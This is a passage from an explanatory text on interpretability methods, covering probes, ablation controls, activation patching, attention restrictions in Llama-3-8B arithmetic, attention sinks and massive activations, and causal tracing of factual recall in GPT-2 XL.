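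Different controls sometimes give the same result. Raj (2026) used three of them in *How Far Can You Steer?*, across 109 steering settings in four models. The learned directions increased the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The three controls, one matched on norm, one on fitting procedure and one on unrelated disruption, all had effects near zero.

Deletion has no strength to adjust, so an experimenter could match its disruption by deleting more random directions until they affect unrelated prompts as much as deleting the probe's subspace does. For Parity, this control would test whether deleting the probe's subspace damages Parity in particular or whether the subspace is important for everything the model does.

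### The most readable layer and the most damaging one

Even with a complete deletion and good controls, the layer where deletion hurts most need not be where the model computes the quantity. It need not be where a probe reads the quantity best, either. Jiang compared the two in pretrained models fine-tuned on Dyck:

| Model | Most readable layer | Drop there | Most damaging layer | Drop there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
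| Pythia-160M | 12 of 12 | 18.6% | 8 of 12 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 23 of 24 | 3.8% | 10 of 24 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M | 24 of 24 | 0.7% | 20 of 24 | 46.3% |

These drops come from deleting a single direction, so they measure how much each layer's output depends on one copy of the bracket count. They also vary widely between seeds. On Parity, Pythia-160M had both peaks in its last layer, and Mamba had no clear peak in damage.

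Elazar and colleagues found a similar mismatch using INLP. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, probes read coarse part of speech well only in the last layers, but deleting it hurt prediction most around layer 3 and at layer 12. Such results don't reveal which layers are responsible for processing a property, as the paper took them to, because the residual stream carries information forward. Suppose layer 5 computes a quantity and layer 20 is the first to use it. Deleting the quantity completely after any of the 15 layers from 5 to 19 has the same effect on layer 20, although only layer 5 computed it.

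Differences in damage between those sites can have other causes. Several later layers may use the quantity, so an early deletion affects more of them. Later layers can also rebuild it from information that survived. Elazar and colleagues tested BERT with the word left unmasked in the input. When they deleted the word's part of speech from any one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. To prevent this recovery, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) deleted a direction at all 80 layers of a language model. That makes the test of necessity stronger but gives no information about location.

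Jiang's strongest results have the same limitation. In the four-layer networks, a probe could almost always read Parity well only at the last layer, so Jiang deleted the direction there. The running parity is also the answer the network has to give. Deleting it just before the output should ruin performance no matter where the network computed it, just as overwriting the final residual vector does.

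The first layer where complete deletion causes damage is more useful than the layer where it causes the most, because it shows where a linear probe can first read a form of the quantity that the model needs. As with patching, though, attention may have brought the quantity there from another token position, and a probe can also read a quantity at a position that never passes it on.

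## A route that passes on one input in base-digit extraction

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, studied a token position where a probe can read a quantity that the position never passes on. They trained small transformers to extract single digits. Each prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and the model has to output the digit at position D of N in base B, counting from the right and starting at 0. The answer is

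⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod B means taking the remainder after division by B.

In base 16, 255 is 15 × 16 + 15, so it has two digits and both are 15. For D = 0, the formula divides 255 by 1, and 255 mod 16 is 15. For D = 1, it divides by 16 and rounds 15.94 down to 15, and 15 mod 16 is 15. For D = 2, it divides by 256 and rounds down to 0, because 255 has no third digit. The model writes each answer as two decimal characters, so the three answers are 15, 15 and 00.

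The formula gives the intermediate quantities to look for inside the model: B^D, the quotient N / B^D, and the rounded quotient. In most language tasks, nobody knows which quantities to look for. Darade and Thorat trained three transformers from different random seeds, each with 10 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 384 numbers. N ranged from 0 to 999 and B from 2 to 30. On pairs of N and B left out of training, the transformers got 99.83% of the answers exactly right on average.

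### The case for arithmetic at the D position

The test prompts give N, then B, then D, then a marker after which the model answers. All three inputs are available at the position of D's digit, so it would be a natural place to compute the quotient. Linear probes supported this idea, recovering B^D at that position with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient with an R² of 0.96.

The model predicts the first answer character at the marker and the second at the first answer character. When Darade and Thorat blocked all attention from these two output positions to the D position, accuracy fell to 32.06%. This drop is consistent with the D position working out the quotient and sending it to the output positions, which would then only have to take the remainder, but it does not prove that the quotient is computed there.

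But losing D alone could cause a drop of that size. For 255 in base 16 there are three possible questions, so a model that received only N and B could still be right at least a third of the time by always giving the answer to one of them. The lesion shows that the route from D to the output is necessary, but not what information it carries.

### What a probe can read before training

The probe results are also less impressive than they look. Darade and Thorat ran the same probes on their untrained networks, with random weights, and found that some of the formula's quantities were already highly readable. A linear regression on the raw values of N, B and D explained much less of the variance in these quantities, so they weren't readable just because they are simple functions of the inputs. Training changed the probes' average R² by between −0.08 and +0.75, depending on the quantity, position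 and layer.

An untrained network can help a probe because it turns its inputs into many nonlinear mixtures, and a weighted sum of enough mixtures can approximate almost any smooth function. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) demonstrated this by passing two random numbers through a fixed nonlinear map and then an untrained network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports a similar result for a network that designs molecules. Probes for the physical and chemical properties of 32,054 molecules did about as well on an untrained copy of the network as on the trained one, although only the trained one could generate useful molecules.

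The digit task makes high probe scores even easier to reach. Darade and Thorat fitted and tested their probes on held-out prompts that contained only ten bases, which allow fewer than 60 combinations of B and D. Most of these combinations would appear in both the fitting and the test data, so a probe with 384 inputs could come close to memorizing the value of B^D for each combination.

The probe's R² of 0.96 for the quotient is weak evidence that any division happens at the D position, because most of the quotient's variance comes from prompts where no division is necessary. The quotient equals N when D is 0 and shrinks quickly as D grows. Suppose B is 16, N is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, and D is equally often 0, 1 or 2. A predictor that outputs N when D is 0, and otherwise a fixed average for that D, would have an R² above 0.99.

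### Changing one input in the donor

To find out what the route carries, Darade and Thorat patched it instead of blocking it. An attention head gives each position a key, which determines how much weight other positions place on it, and a value, which is what those positions receive. Darade and Thorat replaced the D position's keys and values with those from a donor prompt, but only where the output positions read them. Everything else in the run, including the D position's own residual stream, still came from the original prompt, which they call the source.

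Each donor differed from the source in only one input and had a different correct answer. For example, the source N = 255, B = 16, D = 1 has the answer 15. A donor with N = 100 has the answer 6, a donor with B = 10 has the answer 5, and a donor with D = 2 has the answer 0. The table gives the output we would expect after patching, depending on what the route carries.

| The route carries | Donor with N = 100 | Donor with B = 10 | Donor with D = 2 |
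|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| The rounded quotient | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| B^D | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Only D | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The 9s combine values from the source and the donor. If the route carried the rounded quotient, the donor with B = 10 would supply ⌊255/10⌋ = 25. The output positions would still receive the source's base, 16, by other routes, so the output would be 25 mod 16 = 9.

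The results matched the last row. When the donor differed in N or B, 100% of the answers stayed with the source, but when it differed in D, 99.84% switched to the donor's answer. The route therefore relays D, or a signal that depends only on D. If it relayed a quotient, changing N or B would have changed the output.

All four rows agree in the last column. An experimenter who had used only donors with a different D would have transferred the donor's answer almost every time and could have taken this as proof that the route delivers the quotient. The experimenter would also need the donors that changed nothing to test that conclusion.

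The answers also almost always matched those of the source or the donor exactly. A patch that put the network into an unusual state would probably have produced many answers that matched neither.

In this prompt order, D is the last input, so information can leave its position only through the output positions' attention. A quotient formed there could affect the answer only by travelling along the patched route. *Represented Is Not Computed* uses "computed" to mean causally used in forming the answer. The D position may well compute a quotient in the ordinary sense, but the output positions do not use it.

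### When the output positions read D

Darade and Thorat also varied which layers they blocked. One sweep started at the first layer and added deeper ones (layer 0, then layers 0 and 1, and so on), and the other started at the last layer and added earlier ones. Communication in the early layers mattered most. If the output positions waited for the D position to finish a calculation, blocking the late layers should have done most of the damage.

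The early timing is evidence for a relay. The residual stream that enters layer 0 at the D position contains only the embedding of the digit and its place in the prompt, so in layer 0 the output positions can't receive anything from the D position that depends on N or B. By layer 1, the D position could have gathered information about N and B.

A smaller network with 5 layers and a single seed gave similar results. Blocking the route in its first two layers lowered accuracy from 99.89% to 64.46%. Patching the route only at layer 1, with a donor that had a different D, produced the donor's answer in 63.43% of cases, the source's in 21.42%, and neither in the remaining 15%. The results were mixed because the other layers still delivered the source's D. Patching every layer transferred the donor's answer in 99.87% of cases when D was changed, and changes in N and B again transferred nothing.

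For the main networks, the paper gives 95% bootstrap intervals, calculated by resampling the results from the three seeds. With only three values, each interval runs from the lowest result to the highest.

### Where N, B and D meet

If the D position only supplies D, the three inputs must be combined somewhere else. Darade and Thorat searched for that place backwards from the output positions. For each earlier position, they blocked the output's attention to it in layer 0, then in layers 0 and 1, and so on. They kept a connection if the first drop in accuracy exceeded 2 percentage points, and added deeper layers as long as these caused substantial further drops. They then repeated the search for connections into each position they had kept.

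They then blocked the connections into the studied positions, except those they had kept. The networks still answered 93.40% of held-out prompts correctly with 20.25% of the layer-edges (connections between two positions in a particular layer). In the remaining circuit, N, B and D reach the output by mostly separate routes.

This pattern did not depend much on the thresholds. Darade and Thorat repeated the search with nine threshold settings for each network, 27 runs in all. Only one connection joined the routes of two inputs before the output. It ran from the label in front of N to the label in front of B, and it appeared in three runs, all on the same network.

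Darade and Thorat's conclusion that the inputs meet at the output positions is inferred by elimination. The patching experiment shows directly that the output positions take D but no quotient from the D position. The circuit search shows that the model can still produce most answers without the connections that would merge the inputs earlier. The output positions must therefore combine the inputs, but Darade and Thorat did not isolate the heads or MLPs responsible. Those components might follow the formula step by step, calculating B^D and the quotient at the output position, or they might use a different method.

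The search also doesn't show that this circuit is the only one. It blocks one connection at a time, so it can miss redundant connections, like the two copies of XOR in the constructed network. The lost accuracy, about 6 points, must depend on something outside the circuit.

Redundancy could also explain the patching result. The output positions might receive a quotient from the D position but always use one they calculate themselves. Donors with a different N would then change nothing, even though the route delivered a quotient. A fully working backup of this kind is unlikely, because the search kept the separate routes from N and B only where blocking them lowered accuracy. If the D position supplied an adequate quotient, blocking those routes should not have lowered accuracy.

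The training data may have favoured combining the inputs late. Darade and Thorat trained the networks on all six orders of N, B and D, though they ran their main tests on one. Each position in these transformers can use only itself and earlier positions, so the D position can use both N and B in only two of the six orders, while the output positions can use all three inputs in every order because they come last. A network trained only on prompts with D at the end might learn to work out the quotient at the D position and pass it on. The networks are small and their sequences have at most 13 tokens, including the answer, so large language models may handle arithmetic differently.

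### Why an unused quotient might be there

It seems odd that training improves the quotient at the D position when no later position uses it. Darade and Thorat suggest that this could be a side effect of the transformer using the same weights at every position. Weights that help the output positions combine N, B and D may also carry out part of that calculation at the D position.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing, one of three ways they say a position can come to hold a quantity. In direct learning, the quantity helps predict the next token at that position. In pre-caching, later positions use it through attention. In circuit sharing, training develops the quantity for use at other positions, and it also appears at this one because all positions share the same weights.

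They measured direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing in a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, focusing on squares that made no difference to the next legal moves. They estimated how much each of these parts of the training signal had pushed the network towards representing those squares. The 95% intervals were 2.93 to 9.91 for circuit sharing, 0.55 to 3.05 for pre-caching, and −4.69 to 2.74 for direct learning, the only one that includes zero.

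When D comes last in the digit task, the token after its digit is always the answer marker, so a quotient at that position does not help predict it. The patching result counts against pre-caching, since the output positions don't read the quotient. The remaining explanations are circuit sharing and the mixtures already present before training. A method from Rofin and colleagues could separate these two by training a network with one set of weights for the prompt and another for the answer. If the quotient at the D position became no more readable than in an untrained network, circuit sharing would be the likely explanation for the improvement.

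### Choosing donors for other tasks

Experimenters can use the same method wherever they can change one input without changing the others. Each donor's correct answer needs to differ from the source's, or a successful transfer would not change the output. With 255 in base 16, for example, changing D from 1 to 0 leaves the answer at 15. It also helps to write down in advance what each hypothesis predicts for each donor, including mixed answers such as the 9s in the table.

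A route can carry more than one kind of information. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) describes a group of heads in GPT-2-small's IOI circuit that steer later heads away from the repeated name. In the prompt about Mary, John and the apple, these heads could signal either that the repeated name is "Mary" or that it comes first in the sentence. Replacing the names in the donor with random ones changes the repeated name but preserves its position, while swapping the first "Mary" with "John" reverses the position and leaves the repeated name the same.

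The researchers patched the heads' outputs and measured the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one. It was 3.55 without a change, 2.45 with random names, −0.99 with reversed positions, and −3.16 when the donor reversed both signals. Across all six combinations they tried, the result was close to

2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where each signal counts as 1 if it is the original and −1 if it is reversed, and a random name counts as 0. These heads therefore carry both signals, and position has more than twice the weight.

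The combinations were worth testing because changing one input at a time can miss a signal that matters only when another input also changes. In the digit task, the source could be N = 300, B = 16, D = 1, whose answer is 2, and the donor could be N = 500, B = 16, D = 0, whose answer is 4. A route that relays only D should produce 12, the last digit of 300 in base 16, which is not the answer to either prompt.

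Patching from a donor input can also reveal information that probes barely detect. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count objects in simple images. One image contained objects A and B, and another contained only A. Copying A's middle-layer activations from the two-object image into the one-object image changed the model's count from 1 to 2. Since A looked the same in both images, these activations must have contained information about the rest of the scene, even though probes read the total count poorly there.

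In the final layers, probes read the count at the object positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching those positions had no effect. Probe accuracy also passed 90% in the middle layers at the summary position, from which the model gives its answer, yet patching that position changed the answer only in the final layers. The count at the summary position may still have been useful in the middle layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still writing to that position from the rest of the image, in which case later layers could have overwritten the patch before it reached the answer.

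## Limiting where Llama-3-8B can do mental arithmetic

In the digit task, small transformers combined N, B and D at the positions that produce the answer. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, found a similar arrangement in Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer. The model had to answer calculations such as 42 + 20 − 15 without writing out any steps. Each number from 0 to 100 is a single token in this model.

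The model could do this calculation in stages. The position of 20 can attend to 42, so it could compute 62 in an early layer and pass this to the last position, which would subtract 15. Alternatively, the last position could collect all three numbers and do the whole calculation. To find out which happens, Mamidanna and colleagues limited where the model could compute and checked whether it still answered correctly.

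### Making every position wait

Their first technique, context-aware mean ablation, stops positions from learning about each other's numbers in the early layers. If m(x, t, L) is the vector at position t after the first L layers on prompt x, they replace it with

x̃_t = E[ m(x′, t, L) | x′_t = x_t ],

which is its average over prompts x′ from the same task that have the same token at position t. For the position of 20, they run many prompts with 20 as the second number and different first numbers, and average the vectors. The result still reflects that the token is 20 and that it is the second number in a calculation of this form, but nothing about 42.

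This replacement would spoil a running total. Suppose the position of 20 stored the total as a simple magnitude, 62. If the first numbers average 50, the replacement would change the stored total to 70 whatever the first number was, and a model that relied on that total would answer 55 instead of 47.

All the prompts in the average have the same operators, so the position of 15 may still carry the information that the model has to subtract 15. The technique removes information about the other numbers but not about the form of the calculation.

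The second technique, attention-based peeking, restricts which positions each position can attend to. A head computes its attention weights from scores. The experimenters choose a set of permitted positions and set the scores for all others to −∞, which makes their weights 0. Unlike the averaging, this mask works in any layer.

### Two layers of transfer

Mamidanna and colleagues used problems of the form A + B + C to find which restrictions still let Llama-3-8B do the arithmetic. They number the layers from 0 to 31.

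1. They replaced every position's vector with its context-aware average after the first L layers and let the rest of the model run normally. Performance stayed high up to L = 15, so layers 0 to 14 did not have to pass any numbers between positions. At L = 16 it collapsed.
2. With 15 waiting layers in place, they masked attention in all later layers so that only the last position could read the others. This did no further damage.
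3. They then reduced the number of layers in which the last position could read the others. Two layers, 15 and 16, were enough. From layer 17 onwards, the last position worked alone.

The restricted network correctly answered 99.5% of the A + B + C questions that the full model answered correctly. This share is called faithfulness.

This is better evidence of where the model computes the answer than a lesion gives. In the restricted network, the position of B never receives A, so it cannot form A + B. Only the last position receives all three numbers, so the total must form there, in layer 15 or later. Mamidanna and colleagues also applied the model's final output matrix to the last position's intermediate vectors, a technique called the logit lens. The correct answer became clearly visible around layer 24.

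The heads that fetch the numbers also have large lesion effects. The researchers removed heads one at a time from the 64 in layers 15 and 16, always choosing the one whose removal did the least damage. With 59 gone, the restricted network still got 95.5% of the A + B + C questions right. Of the five heads left, one mostly read the first number, another the second and another the third. Removing the head that read the second number lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 8.5%, although its attention pattern suggests that it only relayed that number.

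### Where the restricted network does badly

The same restrictions worked less well for some other calculations, as the table shows. Llama-3.1-8B is a later version of the model.

| Calculation | Llama-3-8B: full model's accuracy | Llama-3-8B: faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B: full model's accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 97.4% |
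| A − B − C | 74.8% | 99.5% | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 31.2% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| A + B | 96.2% | 85.4% | 95.3% | 77.1% |
| A − B | 89.9% | 98.7% | 51.8% | 88.9% |
| A × B | 93.7% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 50.3% |
| A ÷ B | 96.6% | 88.7% | 81.4% | 77.9% |

The 31.2% for A − B + C is weak evidence about the effect of the restrictions, because the full Llama-3-8B gets only 29.6% of these questions right. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the model has no consistent method for answering them. Llama-3.1-8B can do these calculations, and its faithfulness on them is 96.7%.

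Multiplication is a more serious exception. The full Llama-3-8B answers 93.7% of these questions correctly, but it gets 29% of those wrong under the restrictions. It may combine the two numbers somewhere else on some questions, or it may need more than two layers to transfer them, since the layer numbers were chosen for A + B + C.

The figure for A + B probably depends on how the question is written. When the prompt was "The sum of A and B is", with numbers in place of the letters, faithfulness was 100%.

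Two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B, which were already poor at arithmetic, tolerated less restriction. With nine waiting layers and seven or eight transfer layers, their faithfulness on two-number calculations ranged from 44 to 79%.

### Four cruder replacements

Mamidanna and colleagues also tried four other ways of making the positions wait through layers 0 to 14:

- They copied each token's embedding directly to the output of layer 14.
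- They kept the token but averaged over prompts whose other tokens came at random from the whole vocabulary.
- They masked attention in all 15 layers so that each position could read only itself and the first token.
- They ran each token through the layers on its own, with only the usual beginning-of-sequence marker in front of it.

Faithfulness was zero with all four. Context-aware averages also stop the first 15 layers from passing numbers between positions, yet the model still gets almost every A + B + C question right. As with optimal ablation, one harmless replacement shows that losing information about the other numbers did not cause the damage. A researcher who had tried only the mask would have seen nearly perfect accuracy vanish, and might well have concluded that the model combines the numbers in those layers.

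Mamidanna and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copied embeddings and random contexts produce vectors unlike those layer 15 normally receives. The second is that masking and isolated tokens leave out general information about the task, such as the fact that a number is part of a calculation. These explanations are hard to separate because a vector without this information is also unusual for layer 15.

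Another result supports the second explanation. Starting the masked transfer stage at or before layer 6 hurt performance, even though it gave the last position more chances to receive information about the numbers. It also stopped the other positions from gathering general information about the task. Like a permissive brain area, the early layers seem to supply something the calculation depends on without doing the calculation.

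The researchers also cut the last position's attention to every other token except the first, in one layer of the full model at a time. Cutting it in layer 15 caused a large drop on every task, and cutting it in layer 16 did so on all but two. Cutting it in layer 13 also hurt A − B − C, although the restricted network scores 99.5% on those questions without passing any numbers in layer 13. The paper does not explain this. Later layers may depend on layer 13's average contribution, which the context-aware average preserves and the mask removes.

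### Why the first token cannot be masked

All the masks left attention to the first token, the beginning-of-sequence marker, intact because Mamidanna and colleagues found that removing this attention was "devastating". Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the vectors at the first position depend only on the marker. They are therefore the same for every prompt and carry no information about the calculation. This makes the first token in Llama-3-8B a counterpart of the constant unit K in the five-unit network.

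Language models often give the first token most of their attention. In a typical prompt, Llama 405B gives it almost 80% (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*). Researchers call a position that attracts this much attention an attention sink.

Attention sinks occur partly because a head's weights must add up to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to contribute. If the first token's value vector is small, the head can put most of its weight on that token and output almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token, which has the smallest value vector.

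Masking the first token forces the head to redistribute its weight. If α_1 is the first token's weight, the weight α_j on any other position j becomes

α_j / (1 − α_1).

If the first token had 90% of a head's attention, masking that token makes every other weight ten times larger. A head that added almost nothing to the residual stream now adds a large mixture of other tokens' value vectors, and this can happen in many heads at once.

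Barbero and colleagues argue that without sinks, deep models would mix tokens so much that their vectors would become too similar to be useful. When they removed the marker from a prompt for Gemma 7B, attention spread more evenly. Changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", then affected the other positions much more than with the marker present.

In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) separated a sink's content from the attention it absorbs, using vision transformers, where sinks can be image patches. For one kind of sink, setting the vector that heads read there to zero changed little, while blocking attention to the sink was much more disruptive. This sink mattered because it gave the heads a harmless place to put attention weight. A second kind adds a substantial vector to many positions, and zeroing that vector caused large changes. But replacing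 it with the same sink's vector from another image had a much smaller effect, so the sink's contribution was largely constant across images.

They also trained a vision transformer with gates that can turn down a head's output directly. The first kind of sink disappeared, as we would expect if it serves to silence heads. The second kind rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image.

### Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean

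In many language models, the sinks are accompanied by a few very large values in the residual stream. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found at most four of them among roughly 40,000 values in one layer of LLaMA2-7B. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. They occurred at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, always in the same two dimensions.

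Sun and colleagues replaced these values in the layer where they first appear with zero or their mean over 100 texts. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering tests.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
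| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing at most four numbers left the model doing no better than guessing, which would score about 40% on these tests. Replacing those numbers with their mean removes whatever they indicate about the particular text, and it did no harm. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as fixed biases, constants that later layers depend on.

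As a control, zeroing the same number of median-sized activations had no effect. This control is weak because changing 0.2 to 0 is a tiny edit. Setting the largest activations to their means is a better control. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B has a standard deviation of 141, so this often changes it by far more than 0.2.

According to *House of Cards* (2024), the beginning-of-sequence marker in Llama-3-8B always has massive activations when it comes first, and they originate in an MLP. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) removed these activations by holding three of the model's 4,096 dimensions at zero or at their median throughout the network. The share of attention on the first token fell from 67.5% to 4.9%, and the model's average loss per token rose from 3.2 to 14.1. This is worse than the loss of about 11.8 that would result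 from giving all of Llama-3's roughly 128,000 tokens equal probability. Holding three random dimensions fixed had little effect.

This is evidence that massive activations cause the sink in Llama-3-8B, but losing the sink may not explain all the damage. The same intervention left the sink in place in GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, yet it raised the loss from 3.8 to 8.3 in GPT-2 and from 3.4 to 9.2 in Pythia-410m. Li altered the dimensions at every position, so the intervention may also have removed other information. Li also used only eight text sequences.

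Models differ in how much they depend on these values. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeated the zero and mean replacements on a wider range of models and disputed that removing massive activations is always harmful. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that eliminating sinks made performance worse, while moderately weakening them improved it. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), dividing the same total attention capacity into fewer, larger heads produced stronger sinks and better predictions.

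### Reading stages of logic from a layer sweep

A constant that later layers depend on can also distort the results of a sweep, in which researchers ablate each layer in turn. Chen, Yan and colleagues (*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2026) ran a sweep on prompts such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where the answer is "True". They divided each prompt into three parts: facts, an expression and a query. In each layer, they replaced the attention and MLP outputs throughout one part and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer fell.

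In Qwen3-8B, replacing the facts did the most damage in early layers, replacing the expression in middle layers, and replacing the query in late layers. Chen and colleagues call this staged computation. They found the same sequence in four models, including when the expression came before the facts.

Part of this sequence follows from the architecture. The model's answer comes from the last position, so nothing the final layer writes at earlier positions can affect it. If the query comes last, late damage has to be concentrated there. We would also expect early damage at the facts if those positions only hold "True" and "False" until later positions have read them.

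Chen and colleagues take the reversed prompts as evidence that the stages belong to the model and not to the layout of the prompt. But when the expression comes first, its positions have no access to the facts, so the model cannot compute there whether the expression is true. The effect of damaging the expression still peaked between the effects of damaging the facts and the query, so this pattern does not show that the model evaluates the expression at those positions. They may only prepare the expression for use at later positions.

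The replacement value is another problem. In the MLP ablation, for example, they used the average of the MLP's outputs over all T positions of the same prompt,

m̃ = (m_1 + … + m_T) / T.

A context-aware average keeps the token and its position fixed and varies the rest of the prompt. Averaging over positions instead gives every position in the block the same vector, which still contains some information about the facts. It could also spread a massive activation from one position to the others. If an MLP writes 2,600 at the first of 16 positions, the average puts about 160 at every replaced position, where typical values are below 1. This could explain why a few early layers affected all three blocks at once, as Chen and colleagues report. Leaving the first position out of the average would test this explanation.

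They also ablated groups of heads that they had classified by attention pattern. In the Qwen3 models, this did more damage than ablating random other heads. But they had chosen the classified heads partly because ablating them individually caused large drops, so the comparison favoured these heads. They acknowledge that their experiments show when MLPs matter but not what the MLPs compute.

The methods of Mamidanna and colleagues would provide a better test. If the prompt gave the facts before the expression, a mask in every layer could stop the expression's positions from attending to the facts. If the model stayed accurate, it would not need to evaluate the expression at those positions. Context-aware averages, taken over prompts with different truth values, could then show how many layers can pass before another position has to attend to the facts. If the model answered incorrectly with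 the mask in place, the experimenter would still have to rule out damage from the mask itself.

### What the unrestricted model may do

A restricted network that still works shows where the calculation can happen, but the unrestricted Llama-3-8B may also do some of it elsewhere. For example, it could compute 62 at the position of 20 as well as at the last position. The restrictions would then remove the copy at 20 without affecting the answer.

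Mamidanna and colleagues have some evidence that the full model works the same way as the restricted one. The same five heads mattered most for A + B + C in both models, and the correct answer became visible at similar layers. Because the head that reads the first number is important, the full model probably doesn't rely only on a running total at the second number. But they applied the logit lens only to the last position, so it could not have revealed a spare total at another position.

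Patching the unrestricted model would be a more direct test. An experimenter could run the model on 52 + 20 − 15, copy the vector at the position of 20 after layer 14, and insert it at the same position and layer in a run on 42 + 20 − 15. The answer should stay at 47 if the model uses that position only for the number 20, and change to 57 if it uses a running total from there.

The model needs more than the restricted network provides when the same addition appears in a story. The full model answered 99.8% of questions correctly when the prompt said that John has A cookies and Jane has B cookies, and asked how many they have together. The restricted network got only 0.5% of those answers right, and it also failed almost completely on short Python programs. The model may move the numbers in different layers for these prompts, or other positions may contribute to the computation. The failure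 does not show which, because any of the restrictions could have caused it.

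## Restored states and edited layers in factual recall

An arithmetic prompt contains all the numbers the model needs, but to complete "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model has to supply "Seattle" from its weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which layers do this, using a method they called causal tracing. Their paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, reports the best-known restoration experiment, in which they put a clean activation back into a corrupted run.

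### One fact through causal tracing

The method needs three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the experimenter records the probability of "Seattle" and saves the residual stream at every position after every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings.
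3. In the restoration run, the subject is again noisy, but the experimenter puts back the clean vector at one position after one layer. Everything later runs normally.

The effects are differences in the probability of the correct answer:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced this prompt and found that noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.401, that vector's indirect effect would be 0.400. Repeating the third run for every position and layer gives a map of these indirect effects.

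In 2022, Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, numbered from 0. Noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, and they report the total effect as 18.6 points. The table shows how much of this they recovered at the most effective layers.

| Restored activations | Position | Average recovery |
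|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after layer 15 | Last token of the subject | 8.7 points |
| MLP outputs in ten adjacent layers | Last token of the subject | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs in ten adjacent layers | Last token of the subject | 1.6 points |
| Attention outputs in ten adjacent layers | Last token of the prompt | About 8 points |

Restoring the last vector always restores the answer in full, so large effects at the end of the prompt were expected. The new finding was that restoring a single middle-layer vector at the end of the subject's name recovered almost half of the total effect. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs receive a representation of the subject and add facts about that subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the relevant fact to the end of the prompt.

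### What a recovered answer leaves open

When restoring the vector at "le" brings back "Seattle", the other three subject tokens are still noisy, so the vector must carry enough information about the Space Needle for the rest of the network to produce the answer. As with any successful patch, this does not show where that information formed. Layer 15 or an earlier layer might already have added the city to the vector, or the vector might only identify the building, and a later layer might retrieve the city.

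In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a vector as before but held every later MLP at that position to its output from the corrupted run. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that the lower vectors still needed processing by MLPs and the higher ones did not. The result is better evidence of where the computation happens than the recovery itself, because it compares what later layers still have to do to vectors from before and after the middle of the network.

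One complication is that the frozen MLPs write outputs computed from a noisy subject, so freezing them adds false information as well as removing the correct information. Another is that a vector from a higher layer has fewer frozen MLPs after it. Freezing attention in the same way produced no comparable change between low and high layers, so the number of frozen components cannot be the whole explanation. But the MLPs may have added more false information than attention did.

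The measured position of the MLP effect is also imprecise. Restoring a single MLP output had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten at a time. The window labelled layer 17 covers layers 13 to 22. If layer 17 alone produced the effect, every window labelled 12 to 21 would restore the answer, and the map would show a band ten layers wide.

Restoring a window of layers can enlarge an effect as well as spread it out. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared restoring several MLP outputs together with restoring each one separately and adding up the recoveries. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak from joint restoration was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak from the summed recoveries. They suggest that several layers may perform one step together, or that a restored window stops corrupted information from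 passing through it. Neither explanation would justify crediting the effect to the layer in the middle of the window.

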